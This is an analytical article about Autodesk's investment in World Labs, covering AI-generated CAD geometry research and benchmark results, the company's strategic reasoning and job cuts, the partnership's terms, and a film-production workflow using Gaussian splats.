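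Mike Haley, who runs Autodesk's research group, writes in *The next stage in 3D design is here* that the company trained its neural CAD models on real CAD objects so that they would generate B-reps. Real CAD objects are much scarcer than the text and pictures that other AI models learn from. For certain tasks, the neural CAD models can also produce the sequence of commands that builds the shape. An earlier research project, Bernini, generated 3D shapes from text, images and point clouds, which are sets of measured points like those a laser scanner produces.

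The main alternative is to have a large language model write code that operates ordinary CAD software. Haley compares this to hiring a plumber who has read every book on plumbing but never touched a pipe. The comparison is a bit unfair, since code can draw a doorway exactly 900 mm wide. Haley argues more convincingly that language models reach their limits on geometrically complicated requests.

In an interview that Day published with the article, Haley acknowledged that neural CAD itself does not yet produce perfectly precise dimensions. Autodesk's remedy is to pass the models' output to a conventional parametric engine, which can repair the geometry and bring some measurements into tolerance. The designer then corrects the rest. Haley also said that the models recover a full editable history quite well for simple shapes but can have trouble with complex ones, such as swept surfaces, which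 are formed by moving a profile along a path.

Day also asked how B-reps, which suit Fusion, could become a BIM in Revit. Haley replied that a separate model for buildings generates walls, doors and columns as labelled, adjustable objects in Forma, and that software could translate these into Revit objects "over time". If this works as Haley describes, the architect in the example could move a generated door much as they would in any BIM.

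### Research on generating B-reps

Autodesk has not published success rates for neural CAD, but its researchers have published them for earlier models. The best known is *BrepGen* (2024), which Autodesk Research developed with academic partners.

The model arranges a solid as a tree, with faces at the top, the edges of each face below them, and the end points of each edge at the bottom. Two neighbouring faces share an edge, so the tree contains that edge twice. Starting from random noise, four neural networks generate the tree from the top down. They first place each face in a box, then shape the faces, then place the edges, and finally shape the edges and set their end points. Another program then merges nearly identical edges, which establishes which faces touch. In the example wall, the model would generate the edge between the front of the wall and the side of the doorway once for each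 face. If the two copies were too far apart to be merged, the solid would have a leak.

"Nearly identical" is fairly loose by engineering standards. The program merges two edges if the corners of their boxes are within 0.08 units, on a scale where the whole part can be 6 units wide, and their shapes are similar enough. On a 300 mm wide part that filled this range, 0.08 units would be 4 mm. The program then averages the positions of the end points. This makes a closed solid more likely but doesn't make any particular dimension correct.

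The researchers generated 3,000 solids without prompts and counted how many were watertight. They used two datasets: DeepCAD, which contains fairly simple mechanical parts, and ABC, which contains a wider range of industrial designs.

| Model | Parts it learned from | Watertight solids |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD, a model that writes drawing and thickening commands | DeepCAD | 46.1% |
| SolidGen, an earlier B-rep generator | DeepCAD | 60.3% |
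| BrepGen | DeepCAD | 62.9% |
| BrepGen | ABC | 48.2% |
| BrepGen variant that received the correct topology | DeepCAD | 79.8% |

More than a third of the simple parts and about half of the varied ones were therefore unusable as solids. The test was also easy, because nobody had asked for a particular part or size and the parts had few faces. The ABC training set excluded anything with more than 50 faces, and an empty room with four separate walls, one doorway, a plain door, a floor slab and a ceiling slab already has 46.

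These results date from January 2024, and later models have very likely improved on them. Much of the newer work tries to get the topology right. *BrepGen* had tested a separate model that generated only the connections, and just 6.2% of its results were valid. The paper concluded that a model should generate shape and connections together. *AutoBrep* (2025) goes further in this direction by turning faces, edges and connections into a single string of tokens, which one autoregressive model generates in order. *AutoRegressive Generation with B-rep Holistic Token Sequence Representation* (2026) does something similar. *TG-Diff* (2026) instead generates the connections first, then surfaces to fit them. The jump to 79.8% with correct topology suggests that this could work well if the first stage is reliable.

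*AutoBrep* also keeps the existing faces of a partly finished model exactly as they were. When *BrepGen* completed a partly finished bed, it made the legs slightly thicker than the user had drawn them, which an engineer could not accept in a part that has to fit another one. *AutoBrep* still has trouble with screw threads and thin shells, which include many plastic housings. Its developers suggest leaving threads out of the training data, since engineers can take standard bolts from a catalogue.

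### From pictures to editable CAD

*BrepGPT* (2025) can generate a B-rep from an image, which is closer to what World Labs' users would need. But a picture of one part is much easier to convert than a picture of a furnished room, where chairs hide the skirting boards and many kinds of objects touch the walls. A B-rep generated from an image also has no design intent, so an engineer has to add dimensions and rules before editing it safely.

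*A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (September 2026) describes a system in which an AI model that reads images and text proposes the lines, arcs and circles of a drawing. A line is defined by its two end points and an arc by three points, and CAD software converts the positions of these points in the picture into positions on the drawing plane. The system then looks for relations that almost hold, such as two lines of nearly equal length or an angle close to 90 degrees, and proposes them as rules. FreeCAD's constraint solver checks each rule.

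In the door example, such a system might place the doorway's left edge at 598 mm with a slight tilt. It could straighten the edge with some confidence, because doorways are nearly always vertical. Changing 598 to 600 would be a guess, and a builder working on an old house may need the original figure.

### Sketch AutoConstrain

Autodesk already sells an AI feature for the narrower task of adding rules to a drawing. Sketch AutoConstrain, released in Fusion in early 2025, suggests the dimensions and relations that would fix a flat drawing in place. For the doorway, it might suggest the width, the height and the distance from the corner.

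In February 2026, Autodesk's *Q426 Opening Commentary* reported that the feature had delivered more than 3.8 million constraints, up from 2.6 million a quarter earlier. Autodesk had retrained the model and improved the interface in the meantime. Commercial users accepted almost two thirds of the feature's suggestions, and 90% of "those sketches" were fully constrained. If the 90% refers to the accepted suggestions, about 60% of all suggestions were accepted and produced a fully constrained sketch.

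That is good evidence that professionals find the tool useful, and better than a demonstration, because these users were doing their own work. It is less clear how often the suggestions were right. A drawing that fixes the door 2,500 mm from the wrong corner is also fully constrained, and the user may not notice the mistake until the wall changes length.

The training method makes a large difference on this task. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (Casey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a technique from language models. The model proposes several sets of constraints for a drawing, a constraint solver scores each set, and training makes high-scoring sets more likely. The trained model fully constrained 93% of drawings, compared with 34% after ordinary fine-tuning on examples and 8.9% before this training. A solver can check automatically whether a drawing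 is fully constrained or has conflicting constraints, so the model can be trained on a very large number of drawings without a person checking them. An automatic check for whether a scanned wall is load-bearing would be much harder to build.

### What Autodesk has released

Apart from AutoConstrain, the clearest neural CAD release is Building Layout Explorer, an experimental feature in Forma Site Design for commercial users who store their data in the US. It generates possible floor plans from a massing model, which shows a building's rough outer volume, along with the building type and structural material. Autodesk's examples are an apartment block and an office building, and the company warns that some results will be more useful than others. This is acceptable for an early floor plan because the architect expects to discard most of the options.

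Moving designs from Forma to Revit is also getting easier. Architosh (2026) reported in April that a preview version let teams move buildings into Revit from Forma Building Design, a related tool for more detailed design, without exchanging files by hand. All Revit subscribers had access to Forma Building Design by then.

Fusion's text-to-geometry model has taken longer. A month after the announcement, Albright (2025) wrote in *Autodesk Doubles Down on AI* that the model would "eventually" let designers create editable geometry from prompts. In its *Fusion Roadmap 2026*, Autodesk said it was still "working toward" this. In the mid-2026 interview with Day, Haley still spoke of editable histories as something customers would be able to explore later. The September 2026 conference included a session on text-to-CAD in Fusion, which also covered when traditional methods work better.

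Since April 2026, the Fusion version of the Autodesk Assistant chatbot has been able to write and run scripts that operate the software, according to Autodesk (2026). Haley criticised this language-model approach but also expects the best systems to combine it with neural CAD. A short script is probably the best tool available for moving a door by 300 mm in a model that already has the right dimensions.

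### Uses that need no conversion

Many people who work with 3D never need a B-rep or a BIM. A film camera records only what is visible, so if a director wants a door further right, an artist can move it until the shot looks good. Splats are already reaching Autodesk's customers in film. *Autodesk has a big plan for the future of 3D* (Dean, 2026), a July report on the company's new tools for animation and visual effects, includes them.

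Architects don't have to convert a generated scene into a design model when they use it as an early concept image, because they only take an idea from it. A client can use a generated scene to choose between a dark, narrow hallway and a bright, wide one, and the architect can then draw the chosen hallway properly in Revit.

To show a new building in its surroundings, an architect can place an exact model of it inside a splat scene of the existing street. The model keeps its dimensions, and a surveyor's measurements fix its position. The scene shows roughly how the building will look from the pavement. The architect should still photograph the neighbouring houses, because the scene may contain invented details, such as a window, that could mislead a planning committee.

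Robot training needs collision geometry as well as images, because a simulated robot has to bump into things. A rough collision mesh is often enough for a robot that only has to navigate the room, and errors of a few centimetres may do little harm if the training includes many different rooms. Developers might even move the door by a random 300 mm so that the robot learns to find doors instead of memorising one position. If the robot also has to open the door, someone must add a hinge, a handle that turns and a realistic weight.

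## Autodesk's argument for investing, step by step

Andrew Anagnost never set out a formal argument for the investment, but his announcement makes four claims that build on one another:

1. Language models are not enough for designing physical things.
2. Models trained on 3D space supply what language models lack.
3. Autodesk's knowledge of geometry, simulation and its customers' industries complements such models.
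4. Guiding an outside laboratory is a "different path" from building ever-larger models and the infrastructure to run them.

The claim about Autodesk's own knowledge holds up best, and the one about a different path holds up worst.

### Premise 1: language models are not enough

Anagnost credited language models with "remarkable progress", but wrote that designing a bridge or a complex part requires AI that can reason in 3D. Fox's *Autodesk invests in physical AI and 3D modeling with World Labs* summarises a television interview in which he said such AI must also react to physical changes. Haley, who heads Autodesk's research group, wrote that language models "cannot reliably reason with the necessary accuracy and precision" about the three-dimensional world.

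General-purpose models have become much better at CAD since February. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on parts and assemblies from real engineering practice. The model could run code, inspect the geometry it had made and revise it. It received 12 written descriptions, half of which specified only what the design had to do. Its designs met every listed requirement in all 12 cases, and 11 were valid solids.

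In a harder test, the model had to rebuild 11 finished B-reps as parametric models. It produced a file for each in SolidWorks, a widely used CAD program, but five files contained invalid solids. The researchers changed ten dimensions, one at a time, in each of the other six, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. In one failure, making a housing deeper closed up holes that should have stayed open. Only four of the 11 files contained valid solids and handled all ten changes.

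*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) reports a larger test, run for the company gNucleus AI, of 13 AI systems on 100 tasks in FreeCAD, a free CAD program. The systems had to produce editable CAD models with a native history of modelling steps. All three Claude models in the table ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

| Task | Best score of any system | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
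|---|---|---|---|
| Create a part from text | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| Create a part, then an edited version | 44.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | 36.5% | 39.7% |
| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing | 84.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 62.6% | 84.7% |
| All 100 tasks | 61.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 50.9% | 61.0% |

These percentages are average marks, so 61% doesn't mean that the system completed 61 tasks. Each model gets a mark from 0 to 1 for geometry, g, and another for matching the specified dimensions, s. The score is

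r = 2gs / (g + s)

which stays low unless both marks are high. On one task, a connector with 44 specified dimensions, Claude Opus 5.5 got 0.5 for geometry and 0.8 for dimensions, so it scored 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.615. Where a task has at least ten dimensions, each one that is wrong or that the checking program cannot find costs 0.1. Ten such failures therefore bring the whole score to zero. This happened to Claude Opus 5.5 on a steel-truss-like plate with 86 dimensions, of which it missed 12. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 86 right.

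The marking is harsh in some ways, since a correct shape can lose geometry marks because the system divided its surface into different faces from the reference model. But a strict test is reasonable, because a factory that cut the plate with 12 wrong dimensions would probably have to throw it away. Editing remains the weak point, and all 13 systems failed the same five of the 30 create-and-edit tasks.

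*BenchCAD* (2026), a set of 17,900 CAD programs for industrial parts, had pointed to similar weaknesses in the spring. It found that the leading models at the time had trouble with small details, turning a shape into adjustable parameters, and making edits faithfully. Some developers are trying to fix these weaknesses without training a new model. *GOPR-CAD* (2026), for example, describes a system that plans a part as a graph of modelling operations, which ordinary CAD software then carries out.

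Anagnost is still right about bridges. Chen and colleagues tested only single parts and did no structural analysis. Zou and colleagues included assemblies, but only one of the three that the model built from drawings fitted together. In some of the mechanisms it designed from text, the drive was not connected to anything, so it couldn't have moved the other parts.

The gap has narrowed quickly, though, and without a world model. A language model designing a bracket writes commands, and the geometry kernel, the component of CAD software that computes solids, calculates the exact surfaces. The work is also cheap. GPT-6 Astra attempted all 100 of Chen and colleagues' tasks for $318, or about $3 each, and took an average of 14 minutes per task. Zou and colleagues' harder cases took much longer, up to 3 hours 41 minutes, which is too slow for a designer who wants to try several ideas in a morning.

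### Premise 2: models trained on 3D space supply what is missing

The tests suggest that general models mostly can't reliably identify which dimensions depend on which, how parts connect or what each part is for. World Labs' models are an odd source for this information, since a splat scene doesn't record any of it.

In its February funding notice, World Labs gave its aims as "storytelling, creativity, robotics, scientific discovery, and beyond". It didn't promise to help engineers or mention construction and manufacturing, the industries that matter most to Autodesk's revenue.

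The broader premise, that design software needs AI trained on 3D data, is more convincing. But it supports neural CAD, which Autodesk trains on real CAD objects, more than it supports investing in World Labs, which trains on pictures and scenes.

World Labs' approach could supply something that language models lack in two areas. The first is curved shapes. Zou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra pictures of six objects from several sides and compared the outlines of the 3D models it made with those of the originals. The overlap, which is the area both outlines share divided by the area that either covers, averaged between 0.88 and 0.99 depending on the object. The general shapes were therefore good, but GPT-6 Astra often replaced smooth surfaces with flat pieces. A car's control arm, for instance, lost the rounded transitions at its base. Recovering smooth shapes from pictures is close to what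 Atlas does. This is speculation, but a future tool might use a spatial model for the rough form and a language model to turn it into CAD. Someone would still have to supply the scale.

The other is work on places that already exist. Lalith Subramanian, an Autodesk vice president, told Construction Dive that AI that can reason in 3D would help with inspections, reality capture (making 3D records of real places), digital twins and tracking progress on building sites. Here the missing information really is spatial. A site manager who wants to know whether the partition walls on the third floor have gone up needs a model that can interpret a few phone pictures. Atlas's average error, about 10 centimetres at four metres, wouldn't matter much for that question, but it would matter for checking whether the walls were in the right place.

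Anagnost could also reply that he was investing in research rather than in Marble. Justin Johnson, a World Labs co-founder, discussed why there is still no established recipe for building world models in TWIML AI's *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson* (2026). World Labs' later models may therefore look quite different from its current ones. The company also gained simulation expertise when it bought SceniX in July, although that expertise is in simulation for robots.

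Anagnost's announcement gives three examples of what physical-world AI should help design: a bridge, a complex part and an "immersive experience". World Labs' technology already suits the immersive experience, but for the bridge and the part, the premise depends on research that World Labs had not done in February and still hasn't shown.

### Premise 3: Autodesk's knowledge complements such models

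Anagnost made this case in more detail eight days after the investment, when Autodesk reported its annual results. In the opening commentary, Autodesk said that building AI agents for its industries requires three things.

- Data. Agents need large amounts of detailed 3D information about how people design, make and operate physical things. Anagnost said that few companies have access to it.
- Context. In a live project, the right answer depends on the design intent, the current state of the model, regulations, permissions and approvals. Autodesk's software is where many customers keep these records, and Anagnost called it the "natural control point" for agents.
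- Expertise. Autodesk has spent almost a decade building a specialised AI team. On its AI page, Autodesk counts nearly 100 peer-reviewed papers and calls itself the leading publisher of AI research on CAD geometry.

He then said that a company with all this also needs partners around it, "as you saw recently with our investment in World Labs".

CAD test results support the point about context. Current models do fairly well when a prompt lists every requirement, but badly when requirements are implicit, as many are in a building project. An architect who asks an agent to move a door probably won't mention the fire compartment, but the BIM may contain it.

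Simulation could be even more useful, because a model can learn things from it that pictures don't show. World Labs has plenty of pictures of bridges to learn from, but a picture doesn't show how close a bridge is to failing. A structural simulator could in principle score the beams a model generates, much as a constraint solver scored sketches when Autodesk trained its constraint model.

Fei-Fei Li agreed that the two companies fit together. Architosh quotes her as saying that Autodesk's expertise offered a chance to "ground AI in how the world is actually designed and built". She was welcoming an investor, so her agreement is weak evidence of a good fit.

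The advantage may well be smaller than Anagnost suggested. The most valuable data is customers' own designs, and storing a hospital's plans doesn't automatically entitle Autodesk to train on them, let alone pass them to another company. General models have also made progress without Autodesk. The systems in Chen and colleagues' test used FreeCAD, and GPT-6 Astra rebuilt parts in SolidWorks, which belongs to Autodesk's rival Dassault Systèmes. Access to Autodesk's software therefore doesn't seem essential for single mechanical parts.

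It probably matters more in construction, where hundreds of companies may work on one project and an agent needs permission to change anything. Anagnost's argument is strong there, but Autodesk could offer its data, context and simulation tools to any good model, including a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic. In the same commentary, he said that Autodesk's upcoming AI features would combine "frontier models and our proprietary models". So the premise explains why AI companies might want to work with Autodesk, but not why Autodesk should choose World Labs.

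### Premise 4: a "different path"

Anagnost contrasted the investment with the money going into larger models, centralised platforms and "hyperscale infrastructure", the huge data centres that run most commercial AI. He wrote that World Labs' work would follow "human needs and domain expertise rather than scale alone".

World Labs was always close to the other path. AMD and Nvidia, which sell the chips for those data centres, invested in the same round. AMD gave much the same reasons for investing as Anagnost, writing that the hard part of AI was no longer generating text and pictures but understanding space. Atlas is a transformer, like large language models, and its real-time version runs in a data centre. Autodesk needs large-scale computing too. In June, Autodesk (2026) announced a collaboration agreement with Amazon Web Services, one of the biggest operators of data centres.

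By saying "alone," Anagnost didn't rule out World Labs relying partly on scale, though its total funding of about $1.23 billion is small compared with that of the largest AI companies. The lack of an established recipe also supports his argument. A company training a language model knows roughly how much the model will improve with more data and chips. World Labs still has to decide what its models should produce, and an adviser who understands B-reps and BIMs could influence that decision.

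It is unclear how much Autodesk could guide World Labs. AEC Magazine fairly warned that Autodesk was "one voice among several large, technically sophisticated stakeholders". AMD, another of those stakeholders, owned World Labs by November.

Anagnost also called the path "more human-centered", because he believes AI should extend people's abilities rather than replace them. Investors have little control over whether it does. Autodesk's customers include interior designers, and Architosh noted that Interior AI, a product that already used Marble through World Labs' developer interface, carried the line "Fire your interior designer" on its home page.

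### Why a minority stake?

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that Autodesk should work with a company like World Labs. Besides investing, Autodesk could have developed spatial AI alone, paid to use World Labs' models, or bought the company.

#### Building it alone

Autodesk could afford more research of its own. Autodesk (2026) reported spending $1.64 billion on research and development in the fiscal year that ended in January, about eight times the $200 million it invested in World Labs. It also had a product called neural CAD. At the product's launch in 2025, Haley said Autodesk wanted "spontaneous design generation" connected to real-world constraints, according to Cadalyst's *Autodesk University 2025 Manufacturing in the Age of AI*.

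AEC Magazine described Autodesk's own AI so far as "narrowly scoped" and its link with World Labs as a different kind of commitment. Autodesk's neural CAD generates design objects, while World Labs reconstructs places and generates scenes. To match World Labs, Autodesk would have needed different training data and researchers who specialise in turning pictures into 3D. Several of the best-known researchers in that field had founded World Labs.

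In September, after the investment, Autodesk (2026) previewed new AI agents across its three industry clouds, the online platforms for construction, manufacturing and media. The investment therefore seems to add to Autodesk's own research rather than replace it.

#### Licensing the models

Autodesk's cheapest option was to add a feature that used Marble to Forma or Maya, without buying shares in World Labs. Fenestra, a web-based design tool, was already sending users' pictures and prompts to Marble and showing them the finished 3D scenes, as Architosh reported. Autodesk could have done something similar and changed supplier if a better model appeared.

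However, a licence would have given Autodesk the same models as everyone else. A customer can't ask World Labs' researchers to make the next model produce labelled walls. Anagnost said he wanted to exchange ideas and help shape the direction of the research, which happens before there is anything to license.

World Labs still supports software that competes with Autodesk's. It now advertises that Atlas works with Blender, a free 3D program that many artists use instead of Autodesk's Maya.

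#### Buying the company

A full acquisition would have given Autodesk control, but World Labs was reportedly valued at about $5 billion. Autodesk had about $3 billion in cash and securities at the end of January and about $2.5 billion of debt, so it would have had to borrow heavily or pay in shares.

Buying World Labs would also have been unusual for Autodesk. In 2018 it bought PlanGrid for $875 million, according to Fortune, but builders were already using PlanGrid's construction-site software. World Labs, by contrast, had a three-month-old product for making scenes and a research programme that might take years to help an engineer. Autodesk's finance chief, Janesh Moorjani, also told investors in February that the company's priorities were its own research and "targeted and tuck-in acquisitions", which are purchases small enough to fit into an existing business.

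An outright purchase might also have damaged World Labs. Its researchers had joined a startup working on robots, games and films, and some might have left if it became part of a CAD company. AMD later took the risk of an outright purchase.

A minority stake was a sensible compromise for research this uncertain. Autodesk could lose no more than $200 million, would share in any rise in value, and had regular contact with the researchers. But it gave up control, including any say over who might buy the laboratory next, which turned out to be the important drawback.

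### What rivals did

Two of Autodesk's main competitors announced AI projects with Nvidia at about the same time. In January 2026 Siemens, which makes the CAD program NX, expanded its partnership with Nvidia to build what the companies call an industrial AI operating system for design, simulation and factories. In February Dassault Systèmes, which makes CATIA and SolidWorks, announced a partnership with Nvidia to develop "industry world models", AI models grounded in physics and engineering knowledge.

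All three design-software companies were therefore saying that language models needed help with the physical world. Siemens and Dassault chose Nvidia, a large supplier whose chips, simulation software and models they could use immediately. Autodesk invested in World Labs, a young laboratory whose work was further from its customers' needs. Nvidia wants to sell to every software company, so its partners are unlikely to get anything exclusive, but it is also less likely to be acquired. Autodesk accepted a greater risk of getting nothing in return for a better chance of getting something its rivals lacked.

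Dassault's kind of "world model" fits Anagnost's bridge example better than Marble does, because a model grounded in engineering physics would at least address whether the bridge stands up.

### Motives that Autodesk did not state

"This investment reflects a belief I hold deeply", Anagnost said in a statement quoted in Technology Magazine's *Marble Worlds*. He then predicted that the next chapter of AI would belong to systems that understand the physical world.

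AEC Magazine inferred that Autodesk wanted access to researchers who could go beyond its own narrow AI features, and called the deal a "long-horizon bet" whose results customers shouldn't expect to see in their software soon. Construction Dive saw it as part of a wider trend of investors backing companies that apply AI to physical work, such as FieldAI, a robotics startup that had raised $405 million the previous summer.

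Autodesk may also have invested out of fear that AI will erode the business of selling design software. If an agent can produce a good bracket in FreeCAD for $3, some manufacturers may wonder why they pay for Fusion. Autodesk acknowledged investors' worry in its February results, which list "market reaction to disruption from artificial intelligence" among the risks to the company. Moorjani said that recent weakness in the share price had led Autodesk to buy back more of its shares.

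None of this proves that fear drove the investment. AEC Magazine, Architosh and Construction Dive didn't suggest it did, and neither Anagnost nor Moorjani connected the share price with World Labs. But Anagnost was partly answering the same worry when he told investors that new entrants "lack the data and context needed to deliver value". A well-publicised stake in Li's company would have helped Autodesk make that point, whatever its main purpose was.

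### The January job cuts

Autodesk announced the investment 27 days after it announced about 1,000 job cuts, and Construction Dive reported the two together. The timing leaves Autodesk open to the criticism that it was dismissing people while spending $200 million on AI and promising that AI would not replace them.

Anagnost had addressed part of this in January, when he wrote in Autodesk's *Organizational update to our employees* (2026) that the cuts were not "an effort to replace people with AI". The main reason he gave was the end of a multi-year reorganisation of how Autodesk sells its products. The other two, in order of priority, were to put more money into AI, its platform and its industry clouds, and to strengthen corporate departments such as finance.

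The sales explanation fits the company's figures. Autodesk had been moving customers from resellers to direct purchases. CRN's *Autodesk Cuts 7 Percent Of Workforce Amid Push Toward Direct Sales* reports that direct revenue rose 85% to $1.2 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025, while revenue through resellers and other partners fell 31% to $626 million. The investment firm William Blair accepted Autodesk's statement that poor business conditions weren't to blame for the job cuts, because Autodesk expected results above its own forecasts.

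But the cuts did help to pay for AI. Autodesk planned to reinvest part of the savings, which was the main point of Reuters' *Autodesk cuts 7% of workforce to redirect investments to AI, cloud* (2026). The savings weren't immediate, because Autodesk expected the restructuring itself to cost between $135 million and $160 million, mostly for severance and other benefits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Autodesk to Cut About 7% of Staff Amid Sales Reorganization Push* (2026). Neither Autodesk nor these reports said that money from the cuts went to World Labs, and Autodesk's $2.4 billion of free cash flow that year was enough to cover the investment without it.

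Reorganising sales is also not very different from automating them. A few months earlier, Anagnost had told investors to expect "more automation, more self-service" when customers renewed their subscriptions. Software can take over a salesperson's work without being AI, and the effect on the salesperson may be much the same.

Thacker (2026), in *Autodesk lays off a further 1,000 staff*, noted that the layoffs were Autodesk's second round in less than a year, after 1,350 job losses in early 2025, and that both rounds followed strong results. He added that the activist investor Starboard Value had pressed Autodesk for higher returns until they settled in April 2025. Schnitger Corp (2026), in *Autodesk to RIF 7% of staff*, saw the financial logic but called it a shame that Autodesk hadn't found other work for the 1,000 people, and expected many customers to lose the contacts they call for help.

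Autodesk still faced the question of jobs after its September conference. In *Autodesk’s AU26 AI pitch*, Dean (2026) summed up the company's message as AI that helps people make more, and wrote that the question had been "left hanging".

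## What the companies agreed to do together, and what has come of it

Andrew Anagnost said in his February announcement that Autodesk would advise World Labs and that the companies would have "close collaboration at the research and model level". The aims were to exchange ideas, shape the direction of the work and strengthen Autodesk's AI over the long term. Anagnost didn't mention a product, a deadline, a joint team, a seat on World Labs' board or exclusive rights.

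*World Labs Raises $1 Billion as Autodesk Invests $200 Million, Becomes Advisor*, a short press summary from Particle.news, adds that both companies said the agreement excluded data sharing, and that they planned to start with media and entertainment, which mostly means film, television and games.

### Advice, research, data and products

A partnership between a software company and an AI laboratory can involve advice, joint research, data sharing or product integration. Autodesk and World Labs made a different level of commitment to each:

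| Kind of partnership | What it would involve | What the companies said in February |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Autodesk tells World Labs what designers need | Autodesk becomes an adviser |
| Joint research | Researchers from both companies work on the same problems or models | "Close collaboration", with no project named |
| Data sharing | One company gives the other designs or scenes to train on | Excluded |
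| Product integration | One company's models run inside the other's software | Film and games first, with no product or date |

The clearest commitment is that Autodesk will advise World Labs, but this gives Autodesk little power. If Autodesk said that a set designer would rather have a chair as a separate object than sharper wallpaper behind it, World Labs could still choose to improve the wallpaper.

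The phrase "research and model level" is harder to interpret. It could mean that researchers discuss training methods, or that one company's model works on the other's output. Architosh suggested in February that Marble could be combined with neural CAD, Autodesk's AI for generating design geometry, but said that a way to turn picture-based content into precise parametric data was still missing. That would be a good subject for joint research, but neither company said it was working on this.

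The agreement excludes data sharing, which is probably its most important term. Autodesk's 3D data was central to what Anagnost told investors about the company's strength in AI, but World Labs doesn't get that data. This is good for an architect who doesn't want a client's hospital plans in a startup's training set, but it also means World Labs' models can't use Autodesk's files to learn which walls hold up a floor.

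Autodesk could still help without handing over any designs. Suppose it has exact models of 200 rooms. It could make pictures of them, run a World Labs model on those pictures using its own computers, and compare the results with the true dimensions. It might then report that ceilings come out 3% too low on average, and that the worst errors occur in rooms with no visible door. World Labs could use this to improve the model. Neither company has described such a test, and whether a list of errors counts as "data" would depend on a contract that isn't public.

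### Why start with film and games?

Film and games are the easiest place to start because a scene only has to look right. They are also a small part of Autodesk's business. Autodesk's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, gives these figures for the three months to 31 July:

| Product family | Revenue | Share of total | Growth on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, engineering, construction and operations | $1,029 million | 50.3% | 17% |
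| AutoCAD and AutoCAD LT | $500 million | 24.4% | 14% |
| Manufacturing | $385 million | 18.8% | 15% |
| Media and entertainment | $92 million | 4.5% | 15% |
| Other | $40 million | 2.0% | 29% |
| Total | $2,046 million | 100% | 16% |

Media and entertainment revenue grew about as fast as Autodesk's total revenue, up from 5% growth in the previous fiscal year. But even a very successful partnership in this area would barely affect Autodesk's results. If World Labs' technology raised media and entertainment revenue by 10%, Autodesk would take in about $9 million more each quarter. At that rate, it would take more than five years to bring in the $200 million Autodesk invested, before any costs. A 10% increase in architecture, engineering and construction revenue would bring in that much in two quarters.

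Autodesk's product families don't each correspond to a single industry. 3ds Max, for example, is popular for both visual effects and pictures of unbuilt buildings, so tools that Autodesk develops for film can also reach architects. But they would be more likely to reach people who present building designs than to reach structural engineers.

### An example: a dog in a railway station

Suppose a director wants a shot of a dog trotting through an abandoned railway station at dusk. The studio has a painting of the station but no real location to film in. Its artists could use software available in December 2026 to make the shot as follows.

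#### Making the set

A set designer uploads a painting of a station to Marble, which generates the station as a splat scene, including the wall behind the viewer, which the painting doesn't show. If the designer had photographs of a real station, they could use Atlas to reconstruct it instead.

#### Opening it in 3ds Max

In July, Autodesk (2026) announced that artists could bring scenes from "tools like World Labs Marble" directly into 3ds Max. Thacker's *Autodesk releases 3ds Max 2026.2 with editable Gaussian Splats* (2026) lists the three kinds of splat file that the program can open: PLY, the standard format; SPZ, from the mapping company Niantic Spatial; and LCC, from the scanner maker Xgrids.

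The station may be the wrong size in the file. If the ticket office door should be 2.1 metres high but measures 1.9 metres, the artist enlarges the whole scene by a factor of 2.1 / 1.9, or about 1.105.

#### Changing the set

Before the update described in *Autodesk Makes 3D Gaussian Splats an Editable Native Object Type* (Rubloff, 2026), 3ds Max users could include a splat scene in a finished picture, but only as a fixed file. They can now bend or twist the scene with the tools they use on ordinary 3D models, and undo this later because the original splats stay intact. They can also convert the scene into editable points and change each splat's position, size, colour or opacity.

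To remove the bench, the artist has to select and delete its splats. A tool called Soft Selection applies an edit more weakly towards the edge of the selected area, which helps where the bench blends into the floor. The artist still has to fill any hole left underneath.

The same update makes it easier to add weeds between the tracks. An artist can model one weed and have 3ds Max draw copies of it at thousands of points, with random differences in size and angle. The program stores the weed once, so the scene stays fairly quick to work with. The copied object can also be a splat model, such as a scan of a real plant.

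Autodesk describes splats as a format that "accurately represents real-world objects and environments". That fairly describes how a good scan looks, but a scene made from a painting has no real place to match.

#### Animating the dog

Marble's scenes are static, so the movement has to come from another tool. Maya's AI feature, MotionMaker, generates movement for two-legged characters, dogs and horses. The animator draws a path across the waiting room, and MotionMaker produces a trot that the animator can correct by hand.

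Studios can also train MotionMaker on their own animation, under the "Bring Your Own Data" option that Autodesk announced in July. If a dog limps in 20 shots, the studio can record or hand-animate examples of the limp, train a model on them, and reuse that model. A research centre at Sheridan College in Canada has already trained custom models this way.

The dog's paws need a solid surface to stand on, but the station's floor is a fuzzy layer of splats. The animator could use Marble's rough collision mesh as a floor and keep it hidden in the final picture.

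Another option is Flow Studio, Autodesk's online platform for AI-assisted filmmaking. Beier (2026) reports in *Autodesk Flow Studio adds AI Rigging and Neural Layer for character workflows* that an April update added video-based animation and automatic rigging, which gives a character the digital skeleton that moves it. Artists can export the results to Maya, Blender or the game engine Unreal.

#### Rendering the shot

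The artist exports the dog from Maya, imports it into 3ds Max and renders the dog and the station with Arnold, Autodesk's software for producing finished images. Thacker (2026) reported in June that Arnold could now import, relight and render splats. A pillar made of splats can cast a shadow across the dog, and the station can appear in a puddle's reflection.

Setting the scene at dusk may take some work if the painting shows the station at noon, because adding a sunset in Arnold won't necessarily remove the midday shadows. Using World Labs' Relight tool before exporting the scene may help.

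#### What is still missing

| Step | Tool | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the station | Marble or Atlas | Available |
| Open and edit it | 3ds Max | Available since July |
| Animate the dog | Maya or Flow Studio | Available |
| Render dog and station together | Arnold | Available |
| Work more closely between Flow Studio and Maya | Flow Studio | Planned by Autodesk |
| Generate a set from a menu in Maya or 3ds Max | World Labs' developer interface | Technically possible, not announced |
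| Send an edited set back to World Labs' model for more changes | None | Not announced |

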